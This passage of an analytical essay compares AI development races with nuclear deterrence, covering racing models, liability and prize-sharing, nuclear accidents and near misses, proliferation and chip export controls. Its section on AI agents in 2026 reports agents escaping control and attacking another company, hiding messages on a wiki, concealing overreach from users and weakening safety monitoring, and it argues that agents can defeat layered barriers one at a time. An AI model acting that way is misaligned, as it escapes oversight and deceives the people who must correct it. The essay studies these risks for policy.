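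So the AI race may resemble the nuclear standoff more closely than Tan's comparison suggests. His suicide region is a Stag Hunt. The next table shows one developer's expected payoffs, using his payoffs with a prize of 10, a loss of 100, a cost of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to deploy first, so the expected payoff is halfway between −13 and −20.

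| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −20 |
| Developer races | −13 | −16.5 |

Tan considers only the right-hand column, where racing is better by 3.5 however large D is. In the left-hand column, D counts in full and holding back is better by 13.

A developer that is unsure what its rival will do has to weigh both columns. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that the rival will too. If D is 1,000, a 2 per cent chance is enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the developer is certain its rival will race. But the developer needs much more confidence in its rival when the prize is large. With D back at 100 and a prize of 25, just under the upper threshold, it would need to be about 90 per cent sure that the rival will hold back.

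Nuclear history is some evidence about games of this kind, since it shows that bitter enemies can hold back for decades. But restraint was easier for nuclear leaders. Under the formula for a nuclear attack, the prize needed to justify attacking is 1,920 if retaliation is 95 per cent likely, but only 26.25 if it is 20 per cent likely. An AI developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, which is already alarming, therefore has much less reason to hold back than a leader facing a secure second strike. The comparison with nuclear restraint is weaker for AI, and it applies only among developers that both take the danger seriously and think their rivals might stop.

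### When rivals choose their pace

Developers more often decide how fast to go than whether to stop. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If either hurries, both bear an extra expected loss, which we can write as pD. Let V now be the difference in value between coming first and coming second, and let x be the chance that a careful country still beats a hurrying one. Two equally fast countries each have an even chance of coming first, so a country that hurries while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)V and loses pD.

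If a country gains more from hurrying than it loses from the added shared danger, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it loses more, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as a Stag Hunt. Suppose finishing first rather than second is worth 100 and the shared loss is 20. If a careful country has only a 10 per cent chance of beating a rival that hurries, hurrying is worth 40 and both will hurry. If it has a 40 per cent chance, hurrying is worth only 10, and each does better to be careful if the other is. Fear of catastrophe has more effect when cutting corners on safety saves little time.

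Tan's cancellation also appears in the earlier paper by Abraham and colleagues. If its rival hurries, a country suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so it should hurry too. Mutual haste is therefore stable in both versions of their game, however bad the catastrophe. A worse catastrophe can make mutual care stable too, and countries then need some way to show each other that they are being careful.

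They extend the model to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. A country that catches its rival hurrying can punish it by hurrying in every later round. The threat of punishment helps if careful development brings good returns before AGI arrives and AGI is probably still some distance off. As AGI gets close, fewer rounds remain for punishment, and the countries are back in the original game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that adding catastrophic risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

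Rivals can also wait to learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states whose technical knowledge grows randomly each period. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by between 0 and 1. The researchers call this second amount "enmity" because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory.

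Fear of a shared disaster slows this race. If enmity is low enough that a disaster would be far worse than defeat, both states can wait until the technology is safe. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster at each attempt, both states deploy it at every opportunity. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and the two use only the weaker version if they draw level. A more dangerous technology can therefore lower the total risk by deterring states from deploying it, and a modest improvement in safety can have the opposite effect.

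This outcome is possible because a state that waits may find that its rival waits too, a possibility Tan rules out. But Stafford and his co-authors focus on the safest stable outcome, so they partly assume that the rivals coordinate. When the danger is in a middle range, the states avoid the riskiest versions only if each expects the other to do the same. States in the model also have a reason to hurry that they would not have if the risks were private, because winning early ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

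Being behind has a mixed effect. A state with almost no chance of catching up may give up, while one that hates losing and has a fair chance will gamble, then may become more careful if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since players made more unsafe choices after falling behind. However, each player's risks endangered only that player, so the result is much weaker evidence about fear of a shared catastrophe than about the pressure of being behind.

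Unequal rivals may also disagree about when to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, each of which prefers to pause once the risk of catastrophe is above its own threshold. Each threshold depends partly on the gap between the countries' capabilities. If the risk is below both thresholds, both countries race for fear of being overtaken, even though the race may ruin them. In the model, self-interest could lead to a moratorium, but one country might want it long before the other.

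### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that the first developer to deploy a controllable AGI will dominate everyone else, leaving its rival with nothing. Suppose instead that the rival gets a share s of the prize. The threshold for racing becomes

V > I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2s)].

D still cancels out. Giving the rival a quarter of the prize only doubles the threshold in the earlier example, from 1.25 to 2.5. The cancellation therefore does not depend on the winner taking everything, though Tan's emphasis on that assumption might suggest it does.

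If the first deployment does not settle the contest, a developer can let its rival go first, study what goes wrong and deploy a better system later. Abraham and colleagues say that their model leaves out this second-mover advantage and that it could change the game. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

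AGI might not bring such a victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Other scholars it cites think spies would soon erase any lead. A state that kept its nuclear deterrent and stole its rival's methods would lose much less by coming second than Tan supposes. However, if leaders ignore these arguments and wrongly believe that second place means subjugation, they will still race.

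Tan's result is also fragile because D cancels exactly only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. In his own model, this chance falls as a developer spends longer on safety research, and a rival that no longer feels pressed might take more time. Suppose a developer's own hurried system would carry a 20 per cent risk, and an unhurried rival's only 10 per cent. Waiting then lowers the expected loss by a tenth of D. The prize needed to justify racing rises to 13.75 when D is 100, and to 126.25 when D is 1,000. The effect reverses for a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals, because it will see deploying first as safer.

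### Liability and prize-sharing

Because a loss that falls on both rivals cancels out in Tan's algebra, he proposes one that falls only on the leader. A regulator would require a developer to deposit money before deploying, and would keep the deposit if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. With a penalty of X, the threshold becomes (I + pX)/(1 − p), which rises with X.

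He sets the penalty at 2D so that the leader accounts for its rival's loss as well as its own. If D is 100, this raises the threshold from 1.25 to 51.25, the point at which deployment would benefit the two rivals taken together. A penalty of D would be enough to close the suicide region, because it would raise the threshold to 26.25.

Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the scheme would work best for serious but survivable disasters, and that a smaller deposit would still do some good. The required deposit may also be smaller than he calculates. In his equation, the developer loses the deposit only if a catastrophe follows, but in his text, it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. A certain penalty deters more than an uncertain one, so a deposit of 2pD, or 40 in this example instead of 200, would have the same effect. Finding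 someone to collect the deposit is a harder problem. A government could impose such a rule on two companies under its jurisdiction, but no authority could impose one on the United States and China.

The other remedy is to make winning matter less. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to distribute part of any extraordinary gains from AI. If the rivals split the prize equally, neither gains anything by being first. Smaller shares help little. To reach the same threshold of 51.25, the follower's share must be pD/(I + 2pD), or about 49 per cent. An ordinary programme of charitable giving would distribute far too little.

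Tan also does not resolve how an agreement to share the prize would be enforced. If the winner dominates everyone else, nobody can make it hand over half the prize. If others can still enforce the agreement, winning brought less power, and there was less reason to race for it. Prize-sharing is therefore most credible when rivals need it least, though it could still be useful between companies that expect courts and governments to outlast the race.

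Tan also considers inspections. Reliable proof that a rival is years from deploying would let the leader take its time. But if inspections later showed that the rival was about to win, a developer might panic and rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing. Inspections are more promising in a Stag Hunt, because there a developer needs evidence that its rival is holding back before it will do the same.

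### Would a warning shot change anything?

Tan predicts that warning shots would not slow the race by themselves, though some people expect them to make developers more cautious. His examples include an AI trading system that sets off a financial crash and an AI that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Such events would persuade developers that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels. He makes an exception for an accident bad enough to make governments adopt liability rules or prize-sharing.

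This conclusion holds only if, as he assumes, the rival will deploy regardless. Even then, it leaves out that an accident could also lead developers to conclude that catastrophe is more likely. p does not cancel, because a developer that loses control of its system does not collect the prize. But the effect is small. If the estimate of p rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2, and a developer pursuing a prize of 10 would still carry on.

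A warning shot can do much more if rivals might hold back. Suppose both think catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and put the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither would stop even if the other did. If an accident raises both estimates to 15 per cent, they cross the 10 per cent boundary into a Stag Hunt, where mutual restraint is stable. Abraham and colleagues note that even minor accidents might also make being first less valuable, by provoking a public backlash that stalls development.

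An accident will slow the race only if each developer also believes that it has changed its rival's mind. A disaster could create that belief if every developer sees it and knows that the others have seen it. A developer may become more cautious after an accident it keeps secret, but its rivals have no reason to expect restraint.

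## What does nuclear history show about catastrophe by accident?

Deterrence does not prevent accidents, and a developer that loses control of an AI system will not have chosen to cause a catastrophe. The closest nuclear evidence therefore comes from bombs that fell out of aircraft, false computer warnings of attack, and a test that some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere.

### The calculation before Trinity

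The nuclear case most like an AI catastrophe arose before anyone had a bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make nitrogen in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the bomb's builders.

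*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how the physicists dealt with this danger. Robert Oppenheimer traveled to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium work in Chicago, and they agreed that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the first bomb exploded at the Trinity test in July 1945.

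The calculation compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen produces energy with the rate at which hot electrons lose it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if production exceeds loss. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set this out in a classified report in 1946, a year after the test. They called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, though it shrank as the temperature rose. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and corrected it for the electrical repulsion between them. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, years after the test, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the rate and found that it was lower than the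 report had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider than the report had calculated.

The participants remembered different degrees of certainty. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that Konopinski had shown ignition to be impossible, and that Enrico Fermi jokingly offered a bet on it at the test site. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would not have gone ahead had the chance been above about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces that figure to an article Buck published in 1959, so it is a memory from fourteen years later. The 1946 report contains a safety factor rather than a probability. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

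This is encouraging for anyone who expects AI developers to be careful. Even in the middle of a war, the physicists took seriously a shared danger that did not involve retaliation. But they went ahead on theory alone, and the people who judged the theory were the same people who wanted to test the bomb.

### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened to one of the bombs.

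1. As the aircraft broke up, its bomb bay twisted and pulled out a pin that only the crew should have been able to pull. This armed a generator.
2. The falling bomb tugged a cable free, and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because one other switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such devices, knew of about thirty times when switches of this type had operated by accident.

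Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist, reviewed the crash eight years later and found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that this model was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. In 1963, Robert McNamara told officials that only the slightest margin of chance had prevented nuclear explosions in North Carolina and in another crash in Texas.

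It is hard to say how narrow the margin was, because nobody can turn thirty accidental operations into a probability without knowing how many of the switches were in service and for how long. The crash does show how several safeguards can fail together. Designers had fitted a series of devices so that an accident would have to defeat all of them, but most of these devices checked that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling. Both were true in the crash, so once the pin came out, the other steps followed.

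### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, were running test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. The simulated attack somehow reached the live warning display, and the same missiles appeared on screens at the bomber command and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes what followed. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles and then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

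The official account is less alarming. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a White House file, includes a report to Carter from Harold Brown, the secretary of defence. Brown wrote that officers noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The display showed over 200 missiles on their way from submarines, yet the radars were working normally and had detected none. In under six minutes the officers had correctly judged the warning to be false, without raising the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes. Brown concluded that the system had worked, because separate sensors had allowed people to overrule a computer's mistake.

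He also told Carter that this kind of incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The following year Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote of plans for a test facility on a separate site. These were sensible measures, but they dealt with only one cause of false alarms. In May and June 1980 the warning system produced three more, and during the one on 3 June bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed the two June alarms on a 46-cent computer chip and badly designed messages. Brown now advised Carter to expect that some unrelated fault would one day cause another false alarm.

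On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and much depended on the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier, so a crisis was plausible. Petrov nevertheless decided that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports the reasons he later gave: a real attack would have begun with a barrage rather than five missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and ground radar picked up nothing in the minutes that followed. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds in line with the satellites' orbits. Engineers then had the system check its reports against a satellite in a different orbit, according to RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*.

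If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch, so he was an important barrier but not the only one. Deterrence even helped him a little, because he assumed that American leaders feared retaliation and so found it implausible that they would attack with five missiles and leave the rest of the Soviet arsenal intact.

### Normal accidents or high reliability?

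The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. His work began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step leads to the next with no time to intervene. The 1979 NORAD alarm illustrates complexity, since NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong, and the Goldsboro bomb illustrates tight coupling. Perrow added that safety devices are extra parts, so they can create new ways for a system to fail.

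Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and were struck by how rarely these had serious accidents. They concluded that a well-run organisation can make dangerous technology very safe. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they emphasise:

- backup channels for communication and decisions
- authority for the people closest to a problem to act on it
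- a culture that values safety, with constant training
- learning from past accidents and near misses, and imagining new ones

Petrov's decision fits this picture well, as does the use of independent sensors in 1979.

In *The limits of safety*, Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces, which he also used as a hard case in his dispute with Waltz. He found many dangerous incidents and concluded that backups, discipline and trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. Confusion, politics and cover-ups had kept the organisations from learning much. The National Security Archive reports that Sagan made the same criticism of how officials handled the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape, he said, and avoided asking why the command system let such faults spread. He also thought that an alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could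 have ended much worse.

Sagan expected a serious accident in the long run. No accident has produced a nuclear explosion in the thirty-odd years since his 1993 book. That counts slightly against him, but he set no date, and both theories predict many small failures and very few large ones, so it is hard to tell from the record which is right. The individual cases are more informative because they suggest that a backup helps when the original fault can't affect it. In 1979 the radars and satellites had no connection to the test software, so the fault that corrupted the display did not affect them. At Goldsboro, by contrast, a single crash set off one device after another.

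### Why states kept the weapons ready

Governments could have made accidents much rarer by keeping bombs in storage and missiles unable to launch at short notice. They chose not to because they wanted weapons that would always work when a leader gave the order and never at any other time. Each aim makes the other harder to achieve.

Fear of a surprise attack usually led governments to put readiness ahead of safety. The Pentagon kept B-52s in the air with nuclear weapons around the clock so that some would survive if Soviet missiles destroyed their bases. It continued these flights after the Goldsboro crash in 1961, the first clear warning of the danger, and after another armed B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft and crashed in Spain in January 1966. It stopped them only after another crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

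The same fear left very little time for decisions. In 1979 Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that safeguards grew weaker in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted the option of launching missiles before the enemy's had landed. This left less time to confirm that an attack was real. Soviet planners worried that an American strike would kill their leaders, and in the 1980s they developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system that let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles if contact with the leadership was lost.

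The accident record therefore suggests that competing AI developers will take risks despite a shared danger. Nuclear-armed states knew that an accident could ruin them, but they accepted a higher risk of one because they were afraid of falling behind or being caught unprepared. AI developers who are afraid of losing a race have a similar reason to cut back on testing. Each nuclear state also depended on the care its rival took. McNamara doubted that the Soviet Union was spending as much as the United States to prevent an accidental launch. In 1980 reporters asked whether an American false alarm could set off a Soviet one, and an American official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

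Even so, engineers made the weapons much safer over about three decades. Some early American bombs could have produced a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives had gone off at a single point, as they might in a fire or a crash. Later designs prevent this. In 1968 the Pentagon required that an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear explosion. Sandia met such standards with "strong links", which block the firing circuit until they receive a unique signal, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. Aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons have crashed or burned dozens of times without a nuclear explosion.

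### How much was luck?

A long run without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear use in war is p every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since August 1945 without it is (1 − p)^81. Hellman, an engineer who has tried to estimate how often deterrence might fail, points out that even a 1 per cent annual risk would give a child born today worse than even odds of avoiding nuclear war over a lifetime of about 85 years. The table also gives this lifetime risk for several values of p.

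| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in the next 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 35% |
| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 2% | 19% | 82% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 96% |

The last row shows roughly the highest annual risk that fits the record at the usual 95 per cent standard. If the risk were higher, fewer than one in twenty possible histories would go 81 years without a catastrophe. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of years, here 3/81.

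The record is therefore good evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, but it barely helps us tell a fairly safe world from a dangerous one. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 and 1 per cent were equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The real risk has also varied a great deal, and was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. Another problem is that survivors would never find a war that killed everybody in their own past, even if such wars were likely. This problem does not apply to smaller disasters, such as an explosion of the Goldsboro bomb, which would have left many people alive to record it.

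Historians can learn more from the close calls. Benoît Pelopidas led a European project that looked for incidents in which a breach of the rules, or something outside human control such as a technical failure, had prevented an explosion. In CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, he concludes that the world has avoided catastrophe through both luck and deterrence. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that individuals prevented nuclear use several times by disregarding protocol.

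Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, rejects this view. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 supposed nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the incidents ranged from not very close to nuclear war to very distant from it. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, credits restraint to the same fear of nuclear war that Waltz relied on, and adds that a strong taboo has grown up around the weapons.

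None of Tertrais's 49 events led to nuclear use, so the average chance that one of them would do so was probably below about 6 per cent. To that extent, he is right that the typical close call was not very close. But if each had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the world would have had only a 37 per cent chance of getting through all 49, so we could still have needed some luck.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as luck. Both credit people such as Petrov, but Tertrais treats their good judgement as a sign of prudence, while Chatham House stresses that they often had to depart from their governments' planned procedures. Deterrence and prudence explain much of why false alarms, in which somebody has to decide what to do, did not end in catastrophe. They explain much less about Goldsboro, where nobody could do anything once the bomb was falling. A loss of control over AI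 might leave people some decisions to make, but its first stages could be more like Goldsboro, with nobody able to intervene, than like the false alarm Petrov faced.

### AI agents in 2026

AI companies now also have a record of accidents, mostly involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating computers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). In July, a group of its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Another group of agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, which they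 were using as a message board.

In these cases, the agents caused trouble without a malicious user, though the damage was far below a catastrophe. This does not fit *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which says that AI does its harm after release, when people use the models for malicious ends. Such misuse is still a serious danger.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests AI models, includes 25 cases in which agents both went beyond their task and tried to conceal what they were doing. In five, they took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That finding became less reassuring in October, when OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission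 to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

Both of Perrow's properties are easy to find in this record. Agents work with many tools, websites and copies of themselves, and they can make thousands of changes before anyone notices. Their developers are in a hurry, as the Pentagon was when it kept bombers in the air. But OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, a quicker response than the Pentagon's after Goldsboro.

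Reporting is a problem in both fields. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company later said the incident was similar to ones it had already shared, and acknowledged that standards for disclosing such events were overdue. Sagan's history suggests that disclosure matters because people cannot learn from errors that others have hidden. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of their agents' actions and details of the tools the agents use, and give both to investigators on request.

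AI developers have one advantage over the people who handled nuclear weapons, which is that AI systems fail often and usually in small ways, so researchers have far more failures to study. If the small failures resemble the large ones, this supports Shah's hope that developers will correct problems while accidents are still survivable.

But an AI agent is harder to make safe than a bomb. Engineers often protect dangerous equipment with several barriers. If each of four barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. A falling bomb does not search for a way past its last switch, but an agent may try one method after another until it gets past a barrier, then use what it has gained to get past the next. The failures would then no longer be independent, and multiplying their probabilities would make the system look much safer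 than it is.

Nuclear engineers also knew what they had to prevent. Konopinski could compare the energy gained with the energy lost because physicists already understood the forces between nuclei. Sandia's designers knew which circuit to block because the bomb needed a particular electrical signal. No one can yet identify the part of an AI model that must stay switched off, or calculate a safety factor before training the next one. Developers have to test the finished system and hope that the tests resemble the conditions in which it will later be used. The bomb designers had decades to improve devices whose basic physics stayed the same, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year.

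## How easy is entry, and what does each new developer add to the risk?

Any organisation with dangerous equipment can have an accident, so the overall risk depends partly on how many organisations have such equipment. Eighty-one years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Anyone can download an AI model about as good as the best one on the market three months ago.

### Why so few states have the bomb

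Experts expected many more states to get nuclear weapons than did. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. According to *The puzzle of non proliferation*, an essay in Asterisk by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud, Kennedy was relying on a secret study by McNamara, who predicted that eight more states might get the bomb within ten years and that its cost might fall by a factor of two to five. When India tested a device in 1974, the CIA thought ten other countries had the means and the motive to follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons.

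*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that started one and ten that obtained usable weapons. So 21 states explored the option without obtaining weapons, seven of them after starting a programme. One of the ten that succeeded, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

The main physical obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes an industrial plant. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to concentrate the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Few states could do this on a large scale, and other governments tend to notice an attempt. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that it is hard to move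 reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders in secret.

Governments also made entry harder. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had tested nuclear weapons promised not to spread them, while the others promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty was weak at first, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. After India's test, the main exporters agreed on a list of nuclear goods to sell only under inspection. Even then the system had gaps, because under a basic inspection agreement inspectors see only what a state declares. In the 1990s they discovered that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had done secret nuclear work.

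Alliances reduced the demand for the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that did not build one, and the Soviet Union stopped its allies from building one. States that tried risked sanctions or an attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Civil nuclear power was also less of a route to the bomb than people had feared. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civil programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

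None of these barriers is absolute. Dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the American think tank CSIS. Robichaud concludes that most of them weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. But other governments had spent decades reducing the benefits and adding to the drawbacks. The small number of nuclear-armed states is therefore good evidence that outside pressure can limit a dangerous technology, but much weaker evidence that rivals will limit it on their own.

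### How many developers are near the frontier?

Training a leading AI model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, according to Robichaud. The leaders have gained far more computing power since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about two and a half times per year since 2024. At that scale, a small company cannot simply decide to compete for first place.

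Three American companies lead on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into a single score. In an October issue of the same newsletter, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169 and Google's best scored 166. By November a new Anthropic model had reached 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, is close behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's new model 55 points in October, three fewer than the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model also overtook recent ones from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta. With Amazon and Zhipu, another Chinese company, that makes nine developers at or fairly near the frontier,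 which happens to be the number of nuclear-armed states. A looser standard would add others, such as the French company Mistral, which also releases open-weight models.

Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon have also released open-weight models, so a newcomer can start from a finished model and skip the most expensive step. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of these models by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag has varied over the years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. Developers may have reached these scores earlier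 with models they kept private, in which case the real lag is longer.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart advise some caution because a few of the scores rest on only a handful of tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and reported a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

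Some nuclear secrets also leaked quickly, but a state that stole a bomb design still had to make the plutonium. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, though they need computers to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three trillion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary computer.

### Can governments control chips like uranium?

The best reply to worries about easy entry is that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, has a physical bottleneck. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes this supply chain, but casts doubt on whether governments can use it to stop the spread of AI. NVIDIA dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.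 That is a narrower bottleneck than uranium enrichment, which several states have mastered for themselves. Large data centres are also easy to find.

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. American export controls have not fully stopped chips from reaching China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia. Even that many chips would not close the gap with the United States.

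It is less clear how much this gap holds China back. China has roughly a seventh of the American share of computing power, but one of its developers is only about three months behind. Followers need fewer chips because they can learn from published research, hire experienced staff and train their models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation. The shortage has more effect on how widely a developer can use its model than on whether it can build one. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Even if chip controls could not stop a developer from building an AI researcher, they might therefore stop it from running ten thousand copies.

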